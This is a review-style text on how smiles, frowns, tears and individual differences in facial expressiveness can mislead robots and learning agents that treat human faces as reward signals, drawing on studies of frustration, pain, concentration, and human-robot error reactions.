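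The raters could see some difference between delighted and frustrated smiles. They called 84% of the delighted smiles delighted, but only 46% of the frustrated ones. Their main weakness was a tendency to see delight, which they reported for about 62% of all the clips. A rater who chose delight that often at random would have recognised only 38% of the frustrated smiles. The result is better described as a bias towards reading smiles as happy than as an inability to tell the two kinds apart.

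People did worse with photographs. The researchers chose eight stills showing four students each smiling once in frustration and once in delight, and asked 12 people which was which. Nobody got more than four right. If all 12 had guessed at random, this would happen only about once in 225 times, so the photographs probably misled them. According to Hoque and colleagues, a rule that treats Duchenne smiles (AU6 with AU12) as delight would label all eight as delighted, including the four taken during frustration.

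### Why frustrated people might smile

The researchers offer three explanations. The simplest is that the students smiled out of politeness, since they were giving feedback on a form made by colleagues at their university. Hoque and colleagues object that each student was alone in the room, but this objection is weak because the students were talking to a camera and knew that someone would watch the recording.

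Another possibility is that people smile to keep themselves going when something is annoying, and MIT graduate students may be especially practiced at this. Hoque and colleagues doubt this explanation because the actors in the first experiment were also accomplished professionals, and they did not smile. But the actors were only describing an old frustration, so they had nothing to cope with in that moment. Hoque and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which preschool children produced more Duchenne smiles when they failed at a task than when they succeeded, so if smiling is a way of coping with failure, even young children may do it.

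The last explanation is that the students were smiling at an imagined partner. Fridlund's participants, similarly, smiled more when they believed a friend was watching the same tape. A student might smile at the form, or at whoever was responsible for it, to convey something like "I can't believe this is happening to me." This would explain why the students smiled even while filling in the form, when they did not have to speak to anyone.

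More recent evidence supports the idea that people smile at machines much as they do at each other. *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026) reports that older people smiled at a robot as often as at a human conversation partner. Software classified their faces as happy for more than half of the session in 14 cases with the robot and 13 with the human. The researchers took this as a sign that the robot was good at producing positive feelings. But if some of the smiles were polite, this would show only that people were as polite to the robot as to the human.

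The three explanations predict different patterns of smiling when people use an agent. Polite smiles and smiles at an imagined partner should become rarer when the machine seems more like a tool and nobody appears to be watching. Smiles that help people cope should persist in private and might become more common as the agent's mistakes accumulate. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not vary the audience or the number of failures.

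### Later studies in cars and with robots

Driving studies give some support to the idea that smiling accompanies frustration outside MIT as well. In a simulator experiment by Ihme and colleagues, traffic and red lights delayed participants who had to deliver parcels. According to *Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026), trained coders found that the movements associated with frustration included AU12, the smile movement, along with tightened lips, pressed lips and a raised chin. If the other movements occur together with the smile, a program that examined the whole mouth might recognise frustration that a simple smile detector would miss.

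Ngo and colleagues ran their own experiment with 30 people in a simulated self-driving car. In some episodes, the car's voice assistant would not play the music they asked for and kept tuning to stations such as the weather channel, or repeatedly failed to place a food order. Participants rated these episodes as more frustrating than others designed to surprise or confuse them. AU12 ranked fifth among the facial and head movements that differed between the three kinds of episode. Ngo and colleagues connect this with the earlier findings on frustrated smiles, but the ranking does not show whether people smiled more or less when frustrated. The frustrating episodes also made people repeat their requests, so some of the difference in AU12 may have come from talking.

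Studies of faulty robots more often report smiling itself. According to *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Giuliani and colleagues found that people smiled more when a robot made an error, and Stiber found that smiling was one of the most common reactions. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, a later field study of a coffee-making robot, people laughed in response to 35% of the errors. They also laughed for reasons other than an error in 33% of the interactions. Laughter was therefore common both when the robot failed and when it did not, though the two percentages can't be compared directly because one is a share of errors and the other is a share of whole interactions.

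These reactions do not depend on having an experimenter nearby. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, left 23 people alone with a robot arm that dropped a box it was supposed to unpack. Twenty-one of them reacted visibly. Software measured the intensity of 17 facial action units, and 16 of them, including AU12, differed between people's reactions to the error and the rest of the recording. The exception was the lowered brow, AU4, so an agent that relied on frowns would have had little evidence of the error. Participants hardly blamed themselves for the dropped box, so embarrassment about their own performance is unlikely to explain their reactions.

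Errors don't always frustrate people, though, and some of these people may have been amused. People also smile when things go well. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, participants who smiled and nodded along with a robot's dance typically confirmed afterwards that it had danced correctly. One participant's behaviour did not match the answer the researchers expected, but for the others a smile combined with a nod was a useful sign of approval.

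*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) includes an example of a robot responding to an ambiguous smile. In the experiment, a delivery robot stopped too far from each of 40 participants to hand over their items. In one condition, an AI model adapted the robot's apology to the participant's reaction. One woman smiled widely and seemed to laugh, which the model interpreted as "joy and amusement". The robot complimented her on her wonderful laugh, then asked her to pardon the wait. As with the dropped cup, she may well have been amused even though the delivery had failed.

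None of these experiments tested whether frustrated smiles appear and fade faster than delighted ones, and some of their methods would have hidden the difference. Ngo and colleagues smoothed their recordings with a filter that removes most changes faster than about one cycle every ten seconds, which would flatten many of the brief smiles that Hoque and colleagues described. Stiber and colleagues' program classified each third of a second separately and then looked for clusters of error-like frames. This can show that a reaction lasted for a while, but not whether a smile grew slowly or suddenly.

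*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that tracked faces over time to detect signs of miscommunication rather than frustration. Forty people talked with a robot that explained recipes and occasionally interrupted them, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, they pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had made a mistake. The best version of the program scored 0.48 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same approach scored 0.78 on short online clips of people looking obviously confused.

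The gap resembles the one between actors and frustrated students, but the reason seems to be different. The students' smiles were easy to see but misleading, while many of the people talking with the robot showed no recognisable reaction. Seventeen judges watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and tried to tell whether there had been a mistake. They were right only 56% of the time, when answering "no mistake" every time would have scored 70%. We can learn little about slow and fast smiles from the program's results, because it examined only about a second of video around each large facial movement, which is too short to follow a smile that takes several seconds to build.

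A proper test of the timing cue would compare people's smiles during the same activity. For example, half the participants could fill in a form that failed, and the other half could fill in one that worked and displayed jokes. Both groups would have to keep typing, so a difference in how their smiles rose and faded would be much harder to attribute to the task.

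## Other smiles and frowns that carry mixed meanings

Frustration is one of several states in which a face can mislead an agent about reward. Many smiles are directed at another person and have little to do with how an event turned out. People may frown because they are thinking hard. At the height of joy or misery, a face can show how strong the feeling is without showing whether it is pleasant. These expressions mislead for different reasons, so an agent that has learned to discount polite smiles may still mistake a frown of concentration for disapproval.

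### Reward, affiliation and dominance

In 2010, the psychologist Paula Niedenthal and three colleagues proposed that smiles serve at least three social functions. Reward smiles express pleasure and encourage whatever caused it. Affiliative smiles appease people or maintain social bonds. Dominance smiles assert higher status and can express derision. "Reward" here means rewarding oneself or someone else with a smile, not the number that an agent tries to estimate.

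Only the reward smile is direct evidence of a good outcome. A polite guest might give a robot an affiliative smile whether it brought the right drink or the wrong one. A dominance smile could come from someone who feels superior to the robot because it has just failed.

*Functional smiles* (Rychlowska, Jack and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people have distinct ideas of what reward, affiliative and dominance smiles look like. Forty-three American students each watched 2,400 short animations of faces. Every animation showed one or both lip corners rising, along with up to four other facial movements chosen at random. The students had read definitions and examples of the three smiles, such as a reward smile on getting a dream job, an affiliative smile when thanking someone in a shop, and a dominance smile on passing an enemy after winning an important prize. They labelled each animation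 as one of the three smiles or as "neutral/other". The researchers then correlated these labels with the movements to reconstruct each student's idea of each smile.

A second group of 104 students watched the reconstructed smiles and said whether a given label fitted. A third group of 61 watched some of the most recognisable smiles and rated how positive the person seemed to feel.

| Smile | Lip corners | Other typical movements | Detection sensitivity (d′) | Positive feeling, seven-point scale |
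|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Both sides | Raised brows, dimpled cheeks | 0.81 | 5.08 |
| Affiliative | Both sides | Pressed lips, dimpled cheeks | 0.38 | 4.61 |
| Dominance | One side | Wrinkled nose, raised upper lip, raised cheeks | 0.77 | 1.69 |

The sensitivity score, d′, measures how well people separate one kind of smile from the others, where 0 means guessing. The scores here are modest, although Rychlowska and colleagues describe the detection as highly accurate. Half of the smiles the students saw matched the label, so a d′ of 0.81 allows at most about 66% correct answers, and a d′ of 0.38 at most about 58%. The students often accepted reward smiles as affiliative ones, and a program trained on the same movements labelled 21.4% of affiliative smiles as reward smiles. Mistaking affiliative smiles for reward smiles is a serious problem for a learning agent, because it would treat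 politeness as pleasure.

The experiment also shows only that students share some ideas about smiles, not that people with a new job raise their brows or that grateful shoppers press their lips together. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs' smiles with corporate performance* reproduced the main movements of the affiliative and dominance smiles, but not the raised brows or dimpled cheeks of the reward smile. The reward smile, which an agent most needs to recognise, therefore has the least settled description.

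### The Duchenne smile as a test of enjoyment

A simpler approach would be to look for one movement that appears only in sincere smiles. Raised cheeks (AU6) have long been the favourite candidate. In *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile*, Jarrett (2012) describes the traditional view, which was that people can pull up their lip corners at will but cannot control the muscle around the eye.

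In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman, Davidson and Friesen recorded people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and were related to how much positive emotion people reported, while other smiles were not.

Later studies found similar differences. *Smiling in Pain* (Kunz, Prkachin and Lautenbacher, 2013) describes research in which people showed more Duchenne smiles while watching comedy or being tickled than while in pain. At Olympic judo medal ceremonies, gold and bronze medallists tended to show Duchenne smiles, while silver medallists, who had just lost a final, were more likely to smile without raised cheeks. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* reports raised cheeks in 37 of 40 genuine smiles but only 7 of 40 posed ones.

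The main objection is that raised cheeks may simply be a by-product of smiling hard. Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead recorded 32 people watching something amusing and then pretending to be amused. Duchenne smiles were about equally common in both conditions. The difference was in strength, according to *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*. On an intensity scale that ends at 5, coders gave Duchenne smiles an average of 3.11 and other smiles 0.97. Posed Duchenne smiles were stronger than spontaneous ones (3.37 against 2.85).

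Gosselin and colleagues asked people to make one facial movement at a time and found that many could not pull up their lip corners without also raising their cheeks, especially when they pulled hard. If strong smiles raise the cheeks mechanically, the difference between genuine and posed smiles in any one study may depend on how broadly people smiled when posing.

People who are just watching a robot have little reason to fake amusement, so studies of posing don't settle how reliable smiles are as implicit feedback. An agent has to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant states when both produce spontaneous smiles. *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (Girard, Shandar and colleagues, 2019) examined 751 such smiles from 136 people. The participants heard a joke, improvised a song and sang it loudly, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held a hand in ice water. After each task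 they rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt.

Taken alone, raised cheeks predicted amusement, which was 0.22 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of extra cheek raising. Among smiles with equally raised lip corners, this difference fell to 0.08. The strength of the smile itself had an effect of 0.25. Raised cheeks still seemed to add a little information when the smile was strong, but none when it was weak.

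Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) analysed the same smiles again in a longer paper with the same main title. Spice (2021), in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All*, reports their finding that Duchenne smiles made up 90% of smiles when people reported positive emotion and 80% when they reported none.

Suppose that half of the smiles an observer sees accompany positive emotion. With raised cheeks in 90% of those smiles and 80% of the others, seeing raised cheeks increases the probability of positive emotion from 50% to only 53% (0.90 ÷ 1.70). Their absence is more informative because it lowers the probability to 33% (0.10 ÷ 0.30), but only 15% of the smiles would lack them. A Duchenne smile is therefore a poor sign of what the person feels, because raised cheeks accompany most smiles of both kinds.

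These figures may understate what raised cheeks can reveal. Participants gave one rating for each task, so someone who felt a moment of amusement during the ice-water task might still have reported none overall. People in pain also raise their cheeks when they grimace, so many smiles in that task would count as Duchenne smiles whatever the person felt. But an agent in a real home would have the same difficulty with grimaces.

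Sheldon and colleagues defended the older view in 2021, arguing that Duchenne smiles reliably signal the presence and strength of positive emotion, and even a person's usual mood. Krumhuber and Kappas replied in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* that most of the studies cited in the defence were inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. They added that no single study fully supports the idea that Duchenne smiles function only as signs of positive feeling.

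That last standard is stricter than an agent needs, since a sign can be useful without being exclusive. The stronger argument against the Duchenne smile is that it adds little information beyond the strength of the smile, which software can already measure. Duchenne smiling also depends on whether other people are present. In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues (2016) filmed eight-year-olds in the Netherlands and China playing a rigged guessing game, and compared one win and one loss from each child or pair. Duchenne smiles were more common among children who played with a friend than among those who played alone, although both groups had won and lost equally often.

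Raised cheeks (AU6) may also strengthen whatever the rest of the face expresses. Charles Darwin proposed that narrowed eyes mark strong joy in a smiling infant and strong distress in a crying one. *Darwin's Duchenne* (Mattson, Cohn and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea. If he was right, an agent should use AU6 to estimate the size of a reward and other cues to determine whether it is positive or negative.

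### Smiles in pain and embarrassment

Pain is a good test of how reliably smiles signal reward because it is clearly unpleasant. Kunz and colleagues applied heat to people's lower legs for five seconds at a time. Half of the stimuli were 3°C above the person's pain threshold and half were 3°C below it. People smiled in 21% of the painful trials in the first experiment, with 63 students, and in 19% in the second, with 50 couples.

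Both groups smiled more during the painful heat than during the harmless heat. A program that controlled the heater and counted smiles as approval would therefore have learned to turn the temperature up.

Kunz and colleagues suspected that people in pain smile to strengthen social bonds and secure support, which would make these smiles affiliative. Some evidence for this came from the couples, who each took the test alone, with their partner and with an experimenter. They smiled most with their partner and least with the experimenter. If they had smiled mainly out of politeness to a stranger, they should have smiled more with the experimenter.

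However, the social explanation is incomplete. People also smiled more during painful heat than harmless heat when they were alone, although they knew that a camera was recording them. Among the students, it made no difference whether the experimenter could see their faces. Kunz and colleagues also mention the possibility that pain sets off an opposing pleasant reaction as the body tries to restore its balance. Some of the smiles would then reflect real pleasure, but caused by something the person would rather have avoided.

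Embarrassed smiles create a different problem because they may be about the observer's own behaviour. Someone who mistakenly tells a robot to put the milk in the oven may smile from embarrassment when it does. The outcome is bad, but the robot did as it was told. Even if the robot recognised the embarrassment, it would still need to work out whose mistake had caused it.

People also smile to manage disappointment. *No smile like another*, a paper on smiles and emotions, notes that smiling can relieve negative feelings as well as satisfy social expectations. Mui and colleagues describe evidence for both. Preschool children smiled more at an unwanted present when the experimenter was in the room, but older schoolchildren smiled more than younger ones even when they unwrapped a disappointing present alone. An agent therefore can't assume that someone who smiles when alone is pleased.

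### Frowns of concentration and effort

Lowered brows (AU4) might seem a more reliable sign of a bad outcome, since the frown muscle distinguished wins from losses better than the smile muscle did in the wheel games. *Spatial compatibility interference effects* reports that activity in the frown muscle increases steadily as people rate emotional pictures more unpleasant.

But people also lower their brows when nothing has gone wrong. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, an overview of what the upper-face muscles express, links this movement (AU4) to anger, irritation, confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain, physical effort and triumph. For an agent, anger at the outcome implies negative reward, but concentration implies nothing about the outcome. A confused observer may not yet know whether the outcome is good.

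Several experiments have found increased frown-muscle activity during demanding tasks. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* reports this increase in hearing-aid users who were listening hard while looking at a fixed cross. They had nothing difficult to see, so squinting is an unlikely explanation. The paper also describes an earlier visual task in which activity in the frown and forehead muscles gradually increased. In another study, this activity increased with time on the task, especially when the task became harder, and the results were similar for listening and looking.

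It is less clear whether these frowns are free of displeasure. Darwin thought that people everywhere frown when they are puzzled, which suggests a link with mental effort itself. But effort can be unpleasant. *The face of control* presents the frown muscle's activity as a response to the unpleasantness of conflict, such as when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. The review *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* notes that the muscle responds to mental demands, mistakes and negative feelings. Its response to demanding tasks might therefore come from anxiety about their difficulty or from the effort of concentrating.

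Settling that dispute would not remove the problem for a learning agent. A program that teaches chess might treat frowns as negative reward. If its pupil frowns at hard problems, the program learns to set easy ones. The pupil may really find the effort unpleasant but still want to get better at chess. More lessons would not correct the error, because hard problems would keep producing frowns.

Timing may help tell frowns of effort from frowns of displeasure, because effort frowns should build up while the person works and displeasure frowns should follow the outcome. An agent could compare the brow just before and just after a result instead of counting every frown. That comparison might have distinguished losses from wins in the game with the android Einstein. Other movements may also help, since the overview of facial muscles links anger with raised upper eyelids and scepticism with a slight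 backward tilt of the head.

A camera might not capture these differences. EMG can detect muscle activity too weak to move the skin visibly, so some of the frowns in these experiments may have been invisible to an observer.

### Winners, losers and tears of joy

In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov found that stronger feelings make faces harder to read. According to The Conversation, they used photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) reports that they also used photographs of pain, pleasure, grief and joy.

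In the first experiment, 15 people saw only faces, 15 saw only bodies, and 15 saw both. Those who saw only faces were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The other two groups did far better. The groups were small, but the results of three more experiments were in the same direction.

When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, or the reverse, viewers usually judged the emotion by the body. In another experiment, viewers who saw faces without bodies judged positive faces to be negative more often than they judged negative faces to be negative. The final experiment used new photographs of people imitating the winning and losing expressions, and the body again influenced viewers more than the face did.

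Viewers did not realise how little they learned from the faces. Of those who saw faces and bodies together, 53% said they had relied on the face. Among people who only heard a description of the photographs, 80% said they would use the face alone, and nobody chose the body alone. Users asked how a robot should judge their mood would probably recommend that it watch the face, even though the faces in these photographs were little help.

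These were still photographs of brief, extreme moments, and a video would also show what happened before and after. Most moments with a household robot are much calmer, but extreme reactions matter disproportionately because they tend to accompany the largest rewards and losses. If an agent estimated a reward of −10 instead of +10 for its greatest success, it would have to read many small smiles correctly to make up for the error.

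Some positive feelings also produce recognisably negative expressions. Oriana Aragón and colleagues call these dimorphous expressions in *Dimorphous Expressions of Positive Emotion* (2015). Someone may cry at a wedding, or feel what Aragón calls cute aggression, an urge to squeeze a puppy without wanting to hurt it. People who respond like this in one situation tend to do so in others. An agent might therefore be able to learn that its owner growls at things she likes.

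Aragón and colleagues propose that these displays help people regulate overwhelming emotion. BrainFacts' *Cute Aggression* describes a study by Stavropoulos in which cute aggression was associated with greater activity in the brain's reward system. This fits the idea that the underlying feeling is pleasant, but it does not show what the aggressive display is for.

In University of Cincinnati's *Popular Mechanics* (2023), Aragón says that people who see tears of joy out of context think the person is sad, but have no trouble when they know the person has just received an award or met a loved one after a long separation. A learning agent can't always rely on this context. If it has to know that an event was good before it can interpret the tears, it can't use them to learn whether the event was good. The tears may still indicate how much the event mattered.

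### Possible states and distinguishing cues

Body posture has the most direct experimental support of the cues below. Most of the others are inferences from the studies above, and an agent would have to test them on the people it serves.

| Expression | Possible state | Implied reward | Cue that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Enjoyment | Positive | Strong smile on both sides of the mouth |
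| Smile | Politeness or a wish to bond | Unknown | Pressed lips; change in smiling when company arrives or leaves |
| Smile | Superiority or contempt | Unknown; negative if directed at the agent's work | Smile on one side, wrinkled nose |
| Smile | Frustration | Negative | Repeated failures; tightened lips; possibly a short smile |
| Smile | Pain | Negative | Lowered brows; a painful event |
| Smile | Embarrassment | Often negative, but perhaps not the agent's fault | Who made the mistake |
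| Lowered brows | Displeasure | Negative | Frown that begins after the outcome; raised upper eyelids if angry |
| Lowered brows | Concentration or effort | None | Frown that begins before the outcome and builds during the task |
| Lowered brows | Confusion or scepticism | Unknown | Questions; head tilted back if sceptical |
| Face at an emotional peak | Victory or joy | Strongly positive | Body posture |
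| Face at an emotional peak | Defeat, grief or pain | Strongly negative | Body posture |
| Tears | Sadness | Negative | The event that came before |
| Tears | Overwhelming joy | Strongly positive | The event that came before; a smile at the same time |
| Clenched teeth or fists | Anger | Negative | What the person is looking at |
| Clenched teeth or fists | Delight at something cute | Positive | What the person is looking at; the person's past reactions |

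## How people differ in what their faces show

Some faces are more expressive than others, as Gross (2000) notes in *The dissociation of emotion expression from emotion experience*. An agent can cope with this difference more easily than with other kinds, so it helps to separate differences in baseline (the resting expression), gain (how much the expression changes with reward) and sign (whether reward makes the expression more positive or more negative).

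Baseline is the face someone wears when nothing in particular has happened, such as a habitual half-smile. Gain is how far the face moves for a given change in feeling. Sign is the direction of the movement, for instance whether a failure makes this person smile less or more. Suppose four people watch the same robot, and a camera scores their smiles from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| Observer | Smile after a success | Smile after a failure | Difference |
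|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| High baseline | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Low gain | 4.5 | 3.5 | +1 |
| Reversed sign | 2 | 6 | −4 |

An agent that counts every smile above 4 as approval reads the typical observer correctly. With the high-baseline observer, it counts everything as a success and learns nothing. It could recover all the information in her smiles by comparing them with one another instead of with a fixed cut-off.

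When a person's face changes less in response to reward (low gain), the signal is weaker. If the camera's score is off by a point or two, the error can hide a 1-point difference but not a 4-point one. Random errors average out over many observations, but the agent would need about 16 times as many (4²) to be as sure of the 1-point difference as of the 4-point one.

Of the ways people differ, only a reversed link between expression and reward makes a face indicate the opposite of what it usually does, and collecting more observations does not correct this. A program that reads most people correctly can be wrong nearly every time about the few who smile at failures.

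Differences in expressiveness also cause a problem when a robot serves more than one person. If the robot learns from the sum of a couple's smiles, it will mostly learn to please the more expressive partner, even if the other cares more about the result.

### Asking people how expressive they are

The psychologists James Gross and Oliver John published the Berkeley Expressivity Questionnaire in 1995. People rate 16 statements about themselves from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements concern showing negative emotions, four concern showing positive ones, and six concern "impulse strength", or how strong a person's emotional reactions tend to be. A catalogue entry from the US National Institute of Mental Health lists the questionnaire as a measure of facial communication. But impulse strength is closer to what someone feels than to what their face shows, so a person who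 has strong feelings but shows them no more readily than most people could get a high total.

Kupper, Duijndam and Karreman (2020), in *Emotion expressivity in the Dutch*, gave a Dutch translation of an expressivity questionnaire to 209 young adults and 586 people from the general population. Scores hardly changed over six months, with correlations of .84 or more, although the highest, 1.00, is implausible for any questionnaire. The tendencies to show positive and negative emotion were related but distinct, with a correlation of .65 among the young adults and .52 in the general population. A person may therefore show one kind of emotion more readily than the other. If a robot's owner frowns readily but seldom smiles, the robot can infer very little from the lack of a smile.

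The questionnaire records people's opinions of themselves, and someone can hold the same mistaken opinion for six months. Kupper and colleagues compared the answers with questionnaires about personality, mood and self-control, which people also fill in about themselves. The comparison supports the questionnaire as a measure of how people see themselves, but an agent needs to know what their faces would show on camera.

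### Measuring expressiveness on video

Trained observers can rate expressiveness from recordings. In *Assessing Behavioral Dynamics in Group Interactions*, Bleckmann and Wagner had them rate 301 adolescents in 30-second segments, and the ratings agreed with measures of extraversion. Software can now code far more video, and it can count movements instead of relying on an overall impression.

Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, recorded 52 people on video calls with a researcher who pretended to be another participant. They chatted for two minutes, and then the researcher proposed keeping 80% of a bonus they were supposed to share. After they settled the split, they chatted again, and this time the participants were promised more money if the researcher found them likeable. Software tracked 16 action units. Each person received one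 score that combined six measures, including how often the face moved, how long the movements lasted and how varied they were.

People who were expressive in one situation tended to be expressive in the others. Expressiveness correlated at .82 between the two chats and at about .60 between each chat and the argument over money.

In the same recordings, people smiled about as much while a stranger tried to take most of their bonus as they did while getting to know her. None of the seven emotional expressions the software measured differed significantly between the situations, and Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that even the type of expression depends more on the person than on the context. An agent that judged a whole session by its average amount of smiling would mostly be measuring how much that person tends to smile. However, an average can hide a scowl at the moment of the unfair offer,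 and an experiment with about 50 people can easily miss modest differences.

A second study in the same paper used unscripted video calls between 1,315 people in the United States. Here the measures fell into two groups, one for the amount of movement and one for its variety. Many participants made several calls, so the researchers could compare the same person with different partners and at different times.

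| Comparison | People | Correlation for amount | Correlation for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call against the average of the person's other calls | 640 | .74 | .59 |
| First call against last call, at least four months apart | 115 | .55 | .36 |

Kavanagh and colleagues describe expressiveness as a stable trait, which fits the top row better than the bottom one. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of .55 means that someone whose face moved more than average in the first call would do so again in the last about 68% of the time. The drop between the rows probably exaggerates the change, because an odd day affects a single call more than an average over several calls. Even so, a robot that had adjusted to its owner's face in spring should check the adjustment by autumn.

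People's baselines also varied widely in the calls. On average, the software coded 40% of a person's facial activity as "happiness", which in practice means smiling, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The share would be 16% for someone one standard deviation below the average and 64% for someone one standard deviation above it. An agent that used the share of smiling as its success rate would rate itself four times as successful with the second person as with the first, regardless of what it did.

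### Whether expressive people are easier to read

An agent may not learn more from an expressive owner than from a less expressive one. In Kavanagh and colleagues' study, participants reported their own reactions to the call, such as whether they found the researcher's joke funny and whether they disapproved of the 80% offer. The researchers showed muted clips to 176 other people and asked them to judge those reactions. These raters thought the more expressive participants were easier to read, but they did not judge them more accurately.

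More facial movement doesn't help if most of it is unrelated to the event. Participants who described themselves as agreeable were somewhat more expressive (a correlation of .31), so part of the extra movement may have been general friendliness. Some of it was probably involuntary, since expressive people were also worse at keeping a straight face when the researcher leaned into the camera and smiled at them for 15 seconds. But involuntary movement can also be unrelated to the event. Someone whose face moves twice as much in response to everything will smile more broadly both when the robot succeeds and when they hear a joke on the radio.

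The scores in the video studies count all of a person's facial movement without relating it to what the person felt. This mixes baseline with gain, so the scores don't quite measure what an agent needs. For example, someone who smiles constantly could get a high score.

*Spontaneous facial expressivity predicts real-world social network size and richness* (Kavanagh, Balabanova and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes expressive people as easier to read. Other research does suggest that people judge expressive individuals' personalities more accurately. But knowing that someone is outgoing isn't enough to tell whether she liked the way a robot loaded her dishwasher.

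An agent would learn more from a face that closely follows a person's feelings than from one that moves a lot. People also differ in how closely their faces follow their feelings. According to *Don't Hide Your Happiness! Positive Emotion Dissociation, Social Connectedness, and Psychological Functioning* (Mauss, Shallcross and colleagues, 2011), some people smile without feeling pleasure, while others look stoic when they are delighted. A still face isn't good evidence of weak feeling either. When Gross and Levenson asked some people to hide their emotions while watching a film, those people showed less expression but did not report feeling less.

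### Gender, age and culture

Women's faces move more than men's on average. In Kavanagh and colleagues' 2026 analysis of 1,039 people from five sets of recordings, the difference was 0.44 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.56). If that is roughly 0.44 standard deviations, a randomly chosen woman would be more expressive than a randomly chosen man about 62% of the time. Gender and the size of the group in the recording together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in expressiveness. Women in both Dutch samples also described themselves as more expressive on all three parts of the questionnaire.

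These findings don't show whether women express more of what they feel or feel more strongly. The 2026 recordings came mostly from Western countries, so Kavanagh and colleagues also urge caution about the difference between women's and men's expressions.

Age matters even less, at least by people's own reports. Among the Dutch adults, who were 18 to 81 years old, overall expressiveness was unrelated to age. Older people reported showing slightly less positive emotion, but age accounted for about 1% of the variation (a correlation of −.11).

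Software may still have trouble with older faces. López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025) ran standard expression-recognition programs on recordings of 78 people aged 65 or over talking to a virtual coach (*Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*). The programs often classified faces as sad when human annotators had called them neutral. They also tended to label pensive faces sad or neutral, partly because "pensive" was not an available label. An agent using such a program could start with a low estimate of reward before it had done anything. The researchers did not run the same interviews with younger people, so age may not be the cause. They also found marked differences between individuals within the group.

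Culture is the hardest of the three to quantify. The worldwide video study by Cowen and colleagues compared the contexts in which expressions appear, not how much people in each region show. Display rules could affect any of the three properties. A rule to show less feeling would lower the gain, and a rule to smile when disappointed would reverse the sign.

Questionnaires do not solve the problem, because a translation may not measure quite the same thing. Kupper and colleagues mention a Japanese study in which impulse strength was associated mainly with extraversion and openness to experience, while in other countries it was most strongly associated with neuroticism. So two people in different countries may have the same score for different reasons.

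In each case, people within a group vary too much for group membership to be a reliable guide to one person's expressions. An agent that knew only that its owner was a 70-year-old Dutch woman could infer very little about what her expressions signal.

### Parkinson's disease, facial paralysis and autism

Some medical conditions change people's facial expressions without a matching change in what they feel. Parkinson's disease, for example, often makes facial movements smaller and slower. A person with Parkinson's may show less of a feeling without feeling it any less, and their face may look sad or bored at rest because it hardly moves. A robot caring for them could easily mistake this stillness for dissatisfaction.

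Facial paralysis often affects one side of the face, so a smile of real pleasure raises only one corner of the mouth. A program trained on symmetrical faces could mistake this for a dominance smile and record the person's pleasure as a negative reaction.

Differences in facial expression among autistic people are hard to classify as differences in baseline, gain or sign. Kavanagh and colleagues note that atypical facial expression can accompany social difficulties in autistic people, and that some researchers link those difficulties to being harder to read. It is disputed how much of this difficulty in reading comes from autistic people's expressions and how much from readers who have learned from other kinds of faces. For an agent that can learn from the individual, this matters less than whether that person's reactions are consistent.

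In *A Survey on Personalized Affective Computing in Human-Machine Interaction* (2023), Li, Waleed and Salam say that autistic people vary widely in how they express the same state, so a single model for all of them is unlikely to work. They suggest giving programs clinical information about the user but found few that use it. One, a system for robot-assisted autism therapy, took account of each child's clinical assessment, culture and gender.

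Research on ordinary expressiveness offers little guidance for these users. In the first of the 2024 video studies, no participant reported a medical condition that affected how their face moved. A robot designed around the typical face in such data would be a poor fit for many of the people who most need help at home.

### How reactions change during time with a robot

A person's facial expressions can also change as they get used to a machine. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) analysed two sets of recordings for signs of this.

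In the first study, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Player and robot each defended one side of the screen. In games 3 and 4, the robot crossed over to help three times per game, and in games 5 and 6 it crossed over once. The researchers added up the activity of all the action units during these visits. Faces moved more during every visit in games 3 and 4 than during the visits in games 5 and 6.

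However, the visits were not equivalent. In the last two games, the robot came over only after destroying all the enemies on its own side, so players may have reacted less because the help came late. Comparing games 3 and 4 is fairer because the robot used the same strategy in both. Movement was higher at the first visit of game 3 than at the last visit of game 4, which fits the idea that people react less to something they have seen before.

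In the other recordings, a robot called Shutter photographed 40 people six times each. Before each photograph, the robot performed four actions, such as telling a joke or asking the person to smile. Expressiveness declined slightly over the 24 actions, though the correlations were low. It rose within each set of four actions, perhaps because people were getting their faces ready for the camera.

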